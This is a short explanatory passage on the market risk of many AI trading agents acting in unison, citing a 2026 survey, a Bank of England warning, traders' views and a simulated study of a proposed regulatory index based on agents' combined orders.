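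*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and points out a lack of research on how large numbers of agents affect a market. It says that many agents could plausibly exit at once. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Professional traders were sceptical that agents would soon take over their work (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*).

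Regulators could measure some of the missing quantities. Kohli proposes an index based on the agents' total orders, public prices and an estimate of how far orders move the price. In 240 simulated economies, the index from the first half of each run explained 56% of the variation in extreme falls during the second half, while the concentration of model providers explained none of it. Omitting the feedback strength κ did not change the index's accuracy, so in these simulations the size of the agents' combined orders mattered more than how close the market was to a threshold.
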